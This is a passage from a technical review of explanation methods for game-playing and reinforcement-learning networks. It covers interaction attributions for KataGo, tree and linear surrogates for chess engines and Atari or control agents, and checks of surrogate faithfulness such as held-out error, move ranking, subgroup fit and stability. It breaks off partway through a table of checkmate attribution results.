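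An explanation is informative only if it leaves out most of the interactions. Zhou and colleagues kept those more than 15% as strong as the strongest one. However, their published comparison with KataGo's scores adds up all the interactions, including the discarded ones, which guarantees a close match apart from the noise allowance. They don't report how closely the 100 to 250 retained interactions match the scores on their own.

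The discarded interactions could matter because there are so many of them. Ten stones give 2,046 AND and OR interactions, all active on the original board. If 1,800 discarded interactions averaged only +0.001, together they would add 1.8 to the log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to 86%. They may well cancel out, but confirming that requires measuring their sum.

Some of the sparsity may also come from the method. There are almost twice as many interactions as boards, so the method can reproduce the scores in many ways. Even for 1,024 random scores, it could reach the smallest possible total interaction size with at least half of the interactions at exactly zero. KataGo's 80–85% and 90% should be compared with that figure rather than with zero. Shuffling KataGo's scores among the boards and repeating the procedure would show how much of the sparsity comes from the network.

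Li and Zhang, who helped write the KataGo study, had raised a similar doubt in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), asking whether interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaning of their own. They argued that meaningful interactions should be few, should recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task, and should usually push the output in the same direction.

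They tested this on tables of data, images, three-dimensional shapes and finished games of tic-tac-toe. Each input typically had 20 to 80 sizeable interactions. A list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60–80% of those found in a category. Between 50% and 95% of one network's sizeable interactions also appeared in a second network, and the strongest ones recurred most often. For randomly chosen sets, the overlap was usually below 5%.

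This recurrence is better evidence than an exact match, which algebra guarantees. But Li and Zhang also found that interactions recurred less often when the training data contained wrong labels or noisy inputs, and nearly disappeared when a network could classify images by colour alone. The interactions still added up to the network's output in all these cases. Li and Zhang concluded that it was "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network.

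Their tic-tac-toe result offers limited support for the Go study. The boards they analysed all contained the same completed row, so some shared interactions were to be expected. The network also classified finished games rather than judging who was ahead in unfinished ones. For Go, Zhou and colleagues give one example of transfer. Three interactions, each among three stones, carried over to a second board, but one among eight stones did not. They don't report how often interactions transfer.

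Zheng and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to reproduce 20 artificial functions, each a sum of AND terms chosen in advance, so the correct coalitions were known. They scored each coalition by the share of its members' interaction strength that came from interactions containing the whole coalition. The average score was 0.948 for coalitions that the functions always used as a unit, 0.590 for those they sometimes used as a unit, and 0.013 for those they never did. The method can therefore find real combinations when a network has learned them, but a value network for Go may not be built from AND terms.

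The same researchers also studied KataGo again, using ten stones that professional players selected from positions after 40 moves. This time, some of the coalitions came from the network's strongest interactions instead of human suggestions, which makes unfamiliar shapes more likely to appear. But the main text reports the attributions without the scores from the artificial test or any measure of how well a reduced set of interactions reproduces KataGo's evaluations.

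Most later research applies the method to other networks. *Revisiting Generalization Power* finds that interactions that carry over to new data tend to be weaker when they involve more inputs, while those that don't carry over mostly involve an intermediate number of inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the method to language models, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses the same AND–OR split to study networks after some of their parameters are removed.

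Another approach to Go analyses connected groups instead of individual stones. Connected stones of one colour share their liberties (the empty points next to them) and are captured together, so removing a single stone can break up something that players treat as one object. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) links these groups to each other and to empty areas, using KataGo's predictions of who will own each point and a fixed formula that weakens links with distance. This produces a map that a player can read and avoids deleting individual stones, but the researchers decide in advance what form an interaction can take. Zhou and colleagues' method can find combinations of any size among the ten stones, and therefore produces a large number of them.

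## When is a decision tree a better surrogate than a weighted sum?

An exposed king is in most danger while the queens are on the board. After a queen exchange, the same king may be well placed because it can help its pawns. A weighted sum gives king exposure the same weight in every position, so it can't express this change. A decision tree sorts positions with a series of yes-or-no tests and can limit the king test to positions with queens.

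Suppose an evaluation is −100 centipawns when the queens are on the board and White's king is exposed, and 0 otherwise. If the four possible kinds of position are equally common, least squares gives a weighted sum that starts at 25 and subtracts 50 for queens and another 50 for an exposed king:

| Position | Evaluation | Weighted sum | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queens, safe king | 0 | 25 | 0 |
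| No queens, exposed king | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Queens, safe king | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Queens, exposed king | −100 | −75 | −100 |

The weighted sum is off by 25 centipawns every time. It also wrongly lowers White's evaluation by 50 centipawns for the presence of queens when the king is safe. The tree matches every evaluation with only three end points, or leaves: no queens, queens with a safe king, and queens with an exposed king.

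An extra feature for "queens and exposed king" would let the weighted sum account for that combination, but the researcher has to think of the feature first. Thirteen concepts like Stockfish's can form 78 pairs and 286 triples. An algorithm that fits trees can find useful combinations without being given a list of them.

It usually works greedily, one split at a time. For every feature and threshold, the algorithm calculates how much a split would reduce the variance of the evaluations:

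$$\Delta = \mathrm{Var}(N) - \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(N_c).$$

Here $N$ is a group of $n$ positions, which the split divides into smaller groups $N_c$ of $n_c$ positions. The algorithm makes the split with the largest reduction, then repeats the search inside each new group. In an ordinary regression tree, each leaf returns the average evaluation of its training positions.

In the example, the variance starts at 1,875, and a split on either queens or king exposure lowers it by 625. A tree that begins with king exposure would match the evaluations just as well as one that begins with queens, but it would read as "queens matter only when the king is exposed". The order of the tests is therefore not evidence of the order in which a network computes anything.

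A greedy search can also miss a pattern that depends on two features together. Suppose a bishop is worth 30 centipawns less when its own pawns stand on the same colour squares as the bishop, and 30 more when they stand on the other colour. If all four combinations of bishop and pawn square colours are equally common, splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce the variance, so the algorithm's splitting criterion doesn't favour either as the first split.

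Trees also represent sums inefficiently. If an evaluation is a weighted sum of five piece differences, each a whole number from −2 to 2, an ordinary tree needs 3,125 leaves to reproduce it exactly, while a linear surrogate needs five weights.

A linear model tree combines a decision tree with weighted sums by putting a separate weighted sum in each leaf. This would suit chess, where Pálsson and Björnsson found that pieces lose value relative to pawns as the game goes on. A split on the number of pieces would allow different piece values in the middlegame and the endgame. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) notes that linear model trees capture linear relationships better than ordinary trees but are more prone to overfitting and to errors outside the range of the training data. If a leaf overestimates the value of a pawn by 20 centipawns, the error is 20 centipawns in positions with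 one extra pawn but 160 in positions with eight.

### Linear Model U-Trees

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) used decision trees with linear models at their leaves to imitate deep Q-networks. For each action $a$ available in state $s$, these networks output an action value $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value.

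The researchers gathered training data in two ways. In "experience training", they kept the states and actions from the network's own training and recorded the finished network's values for them. In "active play", the finished network played the game, taking random actions at first and more of its preferred actions later. At each step, they recorded the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the network's action value. Active play doesn't require a saved training history.

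The algorithm builds a separate tree for each action. It sorts a batch of recorded states into the leaves and fits a linear model, a weighted sum of the state's features, in each leaf. It adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the squared error. When these adjustments no longer improve a leaf's fit enough, it looks for the split that leaves the least variance in the action values. The new leaves start with their parent's weights, so neighbouring leaves tend to have similar models.

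The variance rule can choose the wrong splits when the leaves are linear models. Suppose we add material to the earlier king example, at 100 centipawns per pawn, with differences from −2 to 2 pawns equally common. The best split on material reduces the variance by 15,000, while a split on queens reduces it by only 625. But the linear model already accounts for material, so the split on queens is the useful one. A tree grown by this rule may therefore contain thresholds where the network's behaviour doesn't change. Liu and colleagues also tried splitting according to the linear model's errors, but they cite earlier work in which this made the result harder to understand.

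They tested the trees on two standard control tasks and the mobile game Flappy Bird. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The table compares their trees with CART, a standard regression tree, and two versions of another method, M5. The errors are mean absolute errors in the action values, and a higher reward is better.

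| Model | Leaves contain | Mountain Car: error | Leaves | Reward | Cart Pole: error | Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | | | | −126 | | | 176 |
| CART | Constants | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157 | 15.97 | 55,531 | 101 |
| M5 | Constants | 0.265 | 780 | −200 | 25.74 | 615 | 66 |
| M5 | Linear models | 0.183 | 240 | −179 | 19.06 | 155 | 50 |
| U-Tree, experience training | Linear models | 0.467 | 621 | −155 | 13.83 | 658 | 146 |
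| U-Tree, active play | Linear models | 0.475 | 453 | −150 | 14.23 | 416 | 148 |

Linear Model U-Trees came closest to the network's reward in Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Flappy Bird. In Flappy Bird, they scored 103 after active play, compared with 123 for the network and 79 for CART. Their action values had a smaller mean error than CART's only in Cart Pole. CART's error was much smaller in Mountain Car and slightly smaller in Flappy Bird, at 0.018 against 0.019. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Puiutta and Veith (2020), nevertheless reports that the U-trees' action values matched the network's better than CART's did, with fewer leaves.

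Liu and colleagues attribute the U-Tree's better play to the states it fits most closely. Early in training, the network often chose poor actions, and CART and M5 gave those early states as much weight as later ones. The U-Tree algorithm processes states in order and fits recent ones more closely. Linear leaves alone can't explain the advantage, since M5 with linear leaves played worse than CART in both tasks. The researchers didn't fit CART or M5 to data from active play, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tree from that of the choice of states.

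In Mountain Car, the best action depends on both speed and position, and the trees produced sensible rules that use both. When the car is moving slowly to the left, the rule is to push right and build up momentum. When it is moving left faster and has nearly reached the top of the left hill, the rule is to keep pushing left so that it starts its run from higher up.

Liu and colleagues also scored each feature by adding up the variance reductions from its splits, after multiplying each reduction by a factor between 1 and 2 that grows with the feature's share of the squared weights in the leaf. In Mountain Car, velocity scored 377 and position 171. But velocity covers a much smaller numerical range than position, so it tends to need a larger weight for the same effect. Unless the features were on a common scale, the factor could account for most of the difference in scores. It couldn't account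 for most of the difference in Cart Pole, where the pole's angle scored 30,542 and the cart's velocity came second with 8,088.

Green and Sheppard (2024) later tested pruning, which keeps a tree small, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*. They found that limiting splits during growth had a mixed or negligible effect, but cutting back branches afterwards brought the tree's action values closer to the network's. Some of the original splits must therefore have made the surrogate less accurate.

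Green and Sheppard also found that the trees usually played more like the agent when the agent's policy was more robust to noise, even after controlling for how well the agent performed. This may be because an agent whose actions change with tiny differences in the state has more decision boundaries to copy. A poor match may therefore reflect an erratic agent as well as a poor choice of surrogate.

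### A tree that imitates actions

Decision trees are the most common surrogates for an agent's policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to a policy, and 17 of them use trees. One of these, *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021), fits a surrogate that predicts the agent's actions, such as moving left or right, but not how the agent evaluates the state.

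The agent, Rainbow, is an improved deep Q-network that takes only pixels as input. A rule such as "pixel 4,212 is red" would explain little, so Sieusahai and Guzdial first converted each frame into a list of objects. Their program halves the frame's height and width, treats the most common colour as background, then groups touching pixels of the same colour into objects called sprites. For each sprite, it records the shape, the position of the lower left corner, and the velocity (the change in position since the previous frame).

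The conversion needs no human labels but produces some odd objects. A character with several colours becomes several sprites. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the ball and paddle are the same colour, so they merge into a single new sprite whenever they touch.

The researchers fitted a decision tree to 25 recordings of each of 13 games. The recordings differed in how long the agent stood still at the start, from 0 to 24 steps. They tested the tree on parts of these recordings that they had held back, and on five new recordings with longer waits. In a harder version, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. These are five of the results for how often the tree predicted the agent's action:

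| Game | Held-back parts | Held-back parts, harder version | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7% | 88.1% | 99.9% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 78.0% | 99.5% |
| Demon Attack | 87.7% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% | 58.0% |

On the new recordings, accuracy was at least 90% in the 11 games with simple graphics. But the only difference between these recordings and the training ones was a slightly longer wait, so they may contain much the same play. In the harder version, accuracy on new recordings ranged from 65% to 99%. It would also help to know how often the agent takes its most common action in each game, because a surrogate that always predicts an action the agent takes 90% of the time is 90% accurate but explains nothing.

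Sieusahai and Guzdial attribute the poor result in Boxing partly to a lack of features that describe objects relative to one another. Ordinary decision trees generally struggle without such features because they test one number at a time against a threshold. Checking whether the opponent is to the player's left requires comparing two positions, which the tree can only approximate with a series of splits. With a feature for the distance between the boxers, one split would be enough. Chess researchers have an advantage because many of Stockfish's concepts already describe relations between pieces.

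The researchers also checked whether the sprites that mattered to the surrogate mattered to the agent. They used a surrogate made of 100 trees to find the changes to important sprites that would most reduce the surrogate's confidence in the predicted action, then gave the agent the altered states. The agent's action changed in 72% of cases on average, from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers did not test equally large changes to unimportant sprites, so the agent may have changed its action in some cases because it is sensitive to almost any alteration.

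### Trees against weighted sums

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared trees with two kinds of weighted sum. Their surrogates also imitate actions. They trained agents with three methods (DQN, PPO and A2C) on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They recorded 1,000 episodes per environment and fitted each surrogate to all the recorded states and actions.

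Logistic regression computes a separate weighted sum for every action and picks the action with the highest result. Linear regression computes only one weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table gives each surrogate's total reward as a percentage of the agent's:

| Game and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
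| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing because they took the same action at every step, which any surrogate can copy.

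Linear regression fails at predicting actions because it treats action numbers as quantities when they are only labels. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the agent fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the average is 2, so the surrogate fires the main engine. Weighted sums that predict evaluations don't have this problem, because an evaluation of 2 does lie between 1 and 3. Logistic regression is a fairer comparison for the tree, and the result is close, with the tree scoring higher in four of the seven comparisons and lower in three.

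The surrogate that earns more reward may not be the one that better matches the agent. In Lunar Lander, the tree chose the DQN agent's action in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but logistic regression played better, earning about twice as much reward as the agent itself. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure, which makes sense for choosing a replacement for the agent but less so for choosing an explanation of it.

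Readable features matter at least as much as the form of the surrogate. One Lunar Lander rule fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than a set speed and its rotation is below a threshold. A Ms. Pac-Man tree starts with three tests that are just as short (feature 13 above 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97, and feature 11 at most 20.08). They lead to action 7, which the agent chose in 99.7% of the 76,141 training states that pass all three. But the features are 16 outputs of an image-processing network, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for.

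### Adding detail where the agent expects low rewards

Any surrogate that divides states into regions needs a rule for where to add more regions. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the agent's own evaluations to decide. Its agents have a policy network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates action values. The surrogate still imitates the actions, and it can predict them with a weighted sum because they are continuous quantities, such as the force on a car.

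Each region has a centre, and every state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest. The method begins by fitting one linear function to a single region. It then uses the critic to evaluate the surrogate's action in each state that is far enough from the centre. It groups the states with the lowest values into clusters and places a new centre in the middle of each cluster. Then it fits a linear function in every region and repeats the process.

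Deproost and colleagues compared this with choosing new centres at random, over 20 runs:

| Task | Agent's return | Critic-driven: return | Regions | Random: return | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

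In the first three tasks, the critic-driven version earned about as much reward as the random one with roughly 40–55% as many regions, or fewer. In Bipedal Walker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot, it earned more than the random version with a third as many regions, but still much less than the agent.

The critic can give the surrogate's action a low value even when the surrogate hasn't made a mistake. If the spacecraft is about to crash whatever it does, every action has a low value, including the agent's own. Comparing the critic's values for the surrogate's action and the agent's action would identify the states where the surrogate's choice is worst relative to the agent's.

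With only a few regions, the result is easy to read. One surrogate for Mountain Car has three. Near the bottom of the valley, the force is

$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567,$$

where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. At $x = -0.573$, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51, to the left. At a velocity of 0.02 to the right, the force becomes +0.29, also to the right. On the left slope, a second formula turns the car around, and on the right slope the force is always 1. Together, the formulas describe a car that backs up one hill to gain speed for the other.

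### How large can a readable surrogate be?

Liu and colleagues' comparison shows the trade-off between a tree's size and how closely it matches the agent's evaluations. In Cart Pole, CART and the simpler version of M5 both predicted a constant value at each leaf. The CART tree had 55,531 leaves, 90 times as many as the M5 tree, and its error was 38% smaller.

A person can still follow a single path through such a tree, which would take at most 16 tests if the tree were perfectly balanced. But the Cart Pole data had only 70,000 recorded steps, so most leaves must have contained just one step. The path to such a leaf separates one state from all the others without describing any general pattern in the network's values.

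Extra leaves don't always improve the match. In Mountain Car, CART had more than twice as many leaves as the M5 tree and a slightly larger error. Linear leaves can reduce the number of leaves further, but each leaf then takes longer to read. In Flappy Bird, the U-Tree from experience training had about 579 leaves, fewer than CART's 700, but with 6,400 pixels as features, its linear models contained about 3.7 million weights. The 117 regions for Bipedal Walker have the same problem on a smaller scale. With 24 state variables and four motors, they contain nearly 12,000 weights and constants, and a reader would also need to find the nearest centre in 24 dimensions.

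The two studies that reported high scores for trees imitating Atari agents don't give the trees' sizes. Sieusahai and Guzdial used their software's default settings, which don't limit a tree's depth, and printed the first three levels of one tree for Breakout. Qian and colleagues also printed only three levels, but they scored the full, unpruned trees. A reader therefore sees at most eight leaves of a tree that may have thousands, and the reported rewards don't apply to the printed part.

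Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to predict a Ms. Pac-Man tree's action in four states. They say they based the questions on the printed tree, but that tree starts by testing feature 13, and the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The study therefore can't show whether people could follow the printed tree, let alone the full one.

A tree too large to read can still be useful for measurement. The weighted sum of Stockfish's thirteen concepts explained only half of the variance in its network's evaluations. Fitting a large tree to the same concepts and testing it on new positions would help show why. If the tree explained much more of the variance, the weighted sum must have missed combinations or curved relationships among the concepts. If it explained little more, it would be more likely that the concepts leave out information the network uses.

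## How can one check that a surrogate is faithful?

A surrogate that attributes most of an engine's evaluation to material will look right to most chess players, even if it matches the engine poorly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviews 362 publications on testing explanations and warns that a plausible explanation need not be correct. It adds that people can't tell whether a strange-looking explanation is the fault of the explanation or the model.

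The word "faithful" causes some confusion. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers often use one name for several properties. They define fidelity as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. Most practical checks measure only how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, which is the narrower sense of fidelity used so far.

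### Error on new positions

A surrogate with enough adjustable parts can memorise the positions used to fit it. Researchers therefore set aside a test set $T$ and measure the error there:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}|f(x)-g(x)|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2, \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}_T(f)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's evaluation and $g(x)$ is the surrogate's. The mean absolute error (MAE) is in the same units as the evaluations, while $R^2$ compares the mean squared error with that of a constant guess. All positions from one game should go on the same side of the split, because consecutive positions differ by a single move and a tree that has memorised one will seem to predict the next.

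This check matters most for large trees, such as the one in the previous section with almost as many leaves as recorded steps, and least for short weighted sums. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted only thirteen weights and a constant to 100,000 positions, so their $R^2$ of 0.497 for Stockfish's network would hardly change on new positions of the same kind. McGrath and colleagues set aside test positions, but neither the preprint nor the main text of the article gives a measure of fit on them.

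$R^2$ also depends on how widely the evaluations vary. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 if the variance is 0.25, but only 0.50 if the variance is 0.02. Adding lopsided positions to the test set can raise $R^2$ without improving the surrogate, so it is a good idea to report the absolute error as well.

A high $R^2$ against the network doesn't show that the surrogate captures what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with a "linearity score", which is the $R^2$ between a network and the best linear surrogate of it. He compared three models on each of two tasks: a network trained on real outcomes, a linear model trained on the same outcomes, and a linear surrogate trained to copy the network. One task was synthetic, learning $y = x\sin x$ with added noise, and the other was predicting medical insurance costs.

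| $R^2$ | Synthetic task | Insurance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate against the network (linearity score) | −0.01 | 0.92 |
| Network against real outcomes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Linear model against real outcomes | −0.01 | 0.78 |
| Surrogate against real outcomes | −0.01 | 0.67 |

The synthetic task confirms that the score is sensible, because the curve is symmetrical around zero and no straight line can fit it. On the insurance task, the surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, yet it predicted real costs worse than the network, and worse even than a linear model trained without the network.

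The 0.11 gap between the surrogate and the linear model needs some caution. If every fit were exact and every score came from the same data, a gap that large would require that a linear correction could remove most of the network's remaining error, raising its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausible. Differences between the training and test data, or some detail of the fitting, may explain part of the gap. But the main point doesn't depend on it, since a linear surrogate that performed as well as the linear model would still miss the network's advantage.

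In chess, a network's advantage over a simple count of features may likewise come from the small part of its evaluations that a surrogate leaves out. A researcher can check this by scoring the network and the surrogate against game results as well as against each other.

### The order of the moves

A surrogate can match evaluations closely and still rank moves badly. In this invented example, White has three possible moves, and the values run from −1 to 1 as in AlphaZero:

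| Move | Network | First surrogate | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The first surrogate's errors are 0.03, 0 and −0.03, for a mean squared error of 0.0006. If its errors were this size across a test set whose evaluations had a variance of 0.25, $R^2$ would be $1 - 0.0006/0.25$, or about 0.998. Yet the surrogate ranks the three moves in reverse order, so a player who relied on it would choose the worst one.

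The second surrogate is too high by 0.2 for every move. If it were off by 0.2 in every position, too high in some and too low in others, its $R^2$ would be only 0.84. But it ranks the moves perfectly, because an error shared by all the moves in a position cancels out when we compare them.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two models agree on the order of moves. It is the number of pairs of moves that both models rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, it is −1 for the first surrogate and 1 for the second. A simpler measure is how often the surrogate and the network have the same top move. This rate should be compared with chance, which is about 3% with 30 legal moves and 100% with only one.

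Neither measure distinguishes a harmless swap between two good moves from a blunder. For that, we can calculate how much value the surrogate's choice gives up by the network's own evaluations:

$$\text{regret} = \max_a f(x_a) - f(x_{\hat a}),$$

where $x_a$ is the position after move $a$ and $\hat a$ is the surrogate's top move. The first surrogate's regret is 0.04. If its top move lost a queen for nothing, the regret could be close to 1.

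If the surrogate copies the network without search, the network should also rank moves without search. McGrath and colleagues, Pálsson and Björnsson, Spinnato, and Zhou and colleagues all built their surrogates to approximate evaluations, and their published measures of fit don't show how well those surrogates would rank moves.

### Different kinds of positions

An average over a whole test set can hide a type of position where the surrogate fails. Subhash and colleagues use the term homogeneity for whether a property such as fidelity is the same across subgroups. In chess, natural subgroups include quiet positions, positions in the middle of an exchange, and endgames. Here are some invented results, with an average evaluation of zero in each group:

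| Positions | Share of test set | Variance | MSE | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side clearly ahead | 60% | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| Balanced and quiet | 30% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| Balanced and tactical | 10% | 0.02 | 0.030 | −0.50 |
| All | 100% | 0.245 | 0.0066 | 0.97 |

The overall $R^2$ of 0.97 comes mostly from lopsided positions, where it is obvious who is winning. In balanced tactical positions, the surrogate does worse than a constant guess. We need the error as well as $R^2$ to judge the quiet positions. The surrogate is just as accurate there as in the lopsided ones, but its $R^2$ is lower because there is much less variance to explain.

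Researchers should choose the groups before they look at the errors, because a long enough search will turn up some group with a poor fit. The number of pieces is an obvious way to group positions for Stockfish, whose network has separate parts for different piece counts.

The source of the positions also matters. Strong players resign lost games, beginners leave pieces hanging, and engines playing themselves may reach positions that people rarely see. A surrogate fitted to positions from one source can rely on correlations that don't hold in another. For example, if the side with more mobile pieces nearly always has more material in human games, a weight on mobility can serve as a proxy for material, but the proxy fails in positions where the more mobile side doesn't have more material.

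The chess studies offer little evidence on this point because McGrath and colleagues and Pálsson and Björnsson each used a single source of positions. Tomašev and colleagues fitted piece values to AlphaZero's own games, but they predicted results instead of evaluations, so a difference from McGrath and colleagues' weights could come from either the positions or the prediction target.

Eshbaugh ran a test of this kind on house prices in California. He trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of the income range and then tried them on the lowest and highest 10%:

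| Incomes | Linearity score | Surrogate's extra error on real prices |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | −0.086 |

The last column subtracts the network's typical error (the square root of its MSE) from the surrogate's. In the richest districts, the surrogate matched the network about as well as before but now predicted real prices better than the network did. The network was less accurate outside the range of its training data, and the linearity score did not reflect this.

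Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the poorest districts to the network being highly nonlinear there. That may be right, but the score could also be low because the network's predictions vary less there, as in the quiet chess positions above. Measuring the gap between the surrogate's predictions and the network's would help to settle the question.

Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage, the range of inputs a surrogate is meant to explain, as something to vary and report. In one example, a tree with seven leaves matched an opaque classifier at 92% of the points on a grid covering the whole dataset. When they fitted unrestricted trees inside smaller and smaller circles around a single point, the trees became simpler and still matched the classifier well.

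They also limited trees to a depth of four or one, and repeated the exercise on medical data with weighted sums that drop their less useful features. There, smaller regions generally gave better matches with fewer features. They recommend fitting surrogates across a range of region sizes to see where the explanation changes, rather than looking for a single correct size.

They drew their test points evenly from each circle, which is reasonable when there are only two features. In chess, this would mean scattering pieces at random, and few of the resulting boards would resemble a real game. A chess surrogate therefore needs a stated source of positions as well as a stated range.

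### Stability

Another check is to fit the surrogate again with different data or a different random seed. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained 500 surrogates for each circle size, each on a fresh sample of 200 points. Surrogates for larger circles were less accurate and varied slightly more from sample to sample. Near the circle size where the first feature's coefficient changes sign, the coefficient could be positive for one sample and negative for the next, so an explanation could not safely rely on its sign.

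A chess researcher can do something similar by sampling whole games at random, with repeats allowed, and refitting the surrogate to each sample. It helps to record how much both the weights and the predictions vary, because when features overlap heavily, the weights can swing widely while the predictions barely change. The surrogate may still be useful for predicting evaluations in that case, but its weights would be unreliable as an explanation.

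McGrath and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from three training runs of the network. These intervals show how much the surrogate's weights vary between runs, but not how much the weights fitted to a single trained network would change with a different sample of positions.

Spinnato reports one set of contributions for each position. These could change with a different random sample of altered boards or, because the search has a time limit, on a slower or busier computer. Running the procedure several times would show whether a difference such as the 0.06 between Stockfish's and Leela's contributions for the same rook exceeds the variation between runs.

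### Comparison with a material count

A surrogate with a dozen concepts should do better than a surrogate that only counts material. We can measure the improvement as a share of what material leaves unexplained:

$$\text{improvement} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{surrogate}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{material}}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{surrogate}}-R^2_{\text{material}}}{1-R^2_{\text{material}}}.$$

Suppose that material alone had an $R^2$ of 0.45 for Stockfish's network. The $R^2$ of 0.497 for all thirteen terms would then mean that the other twelve explained less than 9% of the remaining variance. The 0.45 is invented, but Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted a surrogate to piece counts alone, and its $R^2$ would be the natural figure to use.

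The same comparison is possible for Spinnato's endgame with two white rooks and a black queen. The table below adds a material count that uses the traditional values of 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, converted to an expected score with the Lichess formula:

| Pieces besides the kings | Engine | SHAP surrogate | Material count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One rook (two boards) | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
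| Both rooks | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Queen | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Queen and one rook (two boards) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Queen and both rooks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| *$R^2$ over the eight boards* | | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If all eight boards count equally, the material count matches Stockfish better than the SHAP surrogate does, although nobody fitted it to this position. It does better because its S-shaped curve lets the second rook add less than the first. The SHAP surrogate is better on the actual position, which it matches by construction, while the material count is off by 0.09. SHAP also isn't designed to minimise the average error over all boards. One small endgame can't show which method is better in general, but it shows that an $R^2$ of 0.90 may be less impressive than it sounds.

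Positions where both sides have the same pieces are a good test of whether the other concepts add anything, because a material count gives them all the same score.

### Tests with a known answer

All the checks so far compare outputs. To test the explanation itself, we need a model whose workings we already know. Pálsson and Björnsson used Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, and their surrogate reproduced it almost exactly.

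That test was easy, however, because the surrogate had every term that the evaluation uses. A harder test would leave one out. Suppose an evaluation is the sum of material and king safety, which are uncorrelated, and the surrogate has only material and mobility. Mobility isn't part of the evaluation, but it has a correlation of 0.6 with king safety and none with material. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1, the surrogate will give mobility a weight of 0.6, although the correct weight is zero, and its $R^2$ will be 0.68. Leaving out each of Stockfish's thirteen terms in turn would show how far the other weights shift when a concept is missing, which is closer to the situation with a neural network.

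Mücke and Pfahler used the rules of chess as another source of known answers. They collected 30 million positions from games on Lichess, divided almost equally among checkmate, check and no check. For each position, a program marked the squares that explain its status. In a checkmate, for example, it marked every piece whose removal would end the mate. They then trained a network to classify the positions, and it reached 99% accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Finally, they compared the output of several attribution methods with the marked squares.

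Here are some of the results for checkmate, where a lower number means a closer match:

| Method | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.05 | 10.22 |
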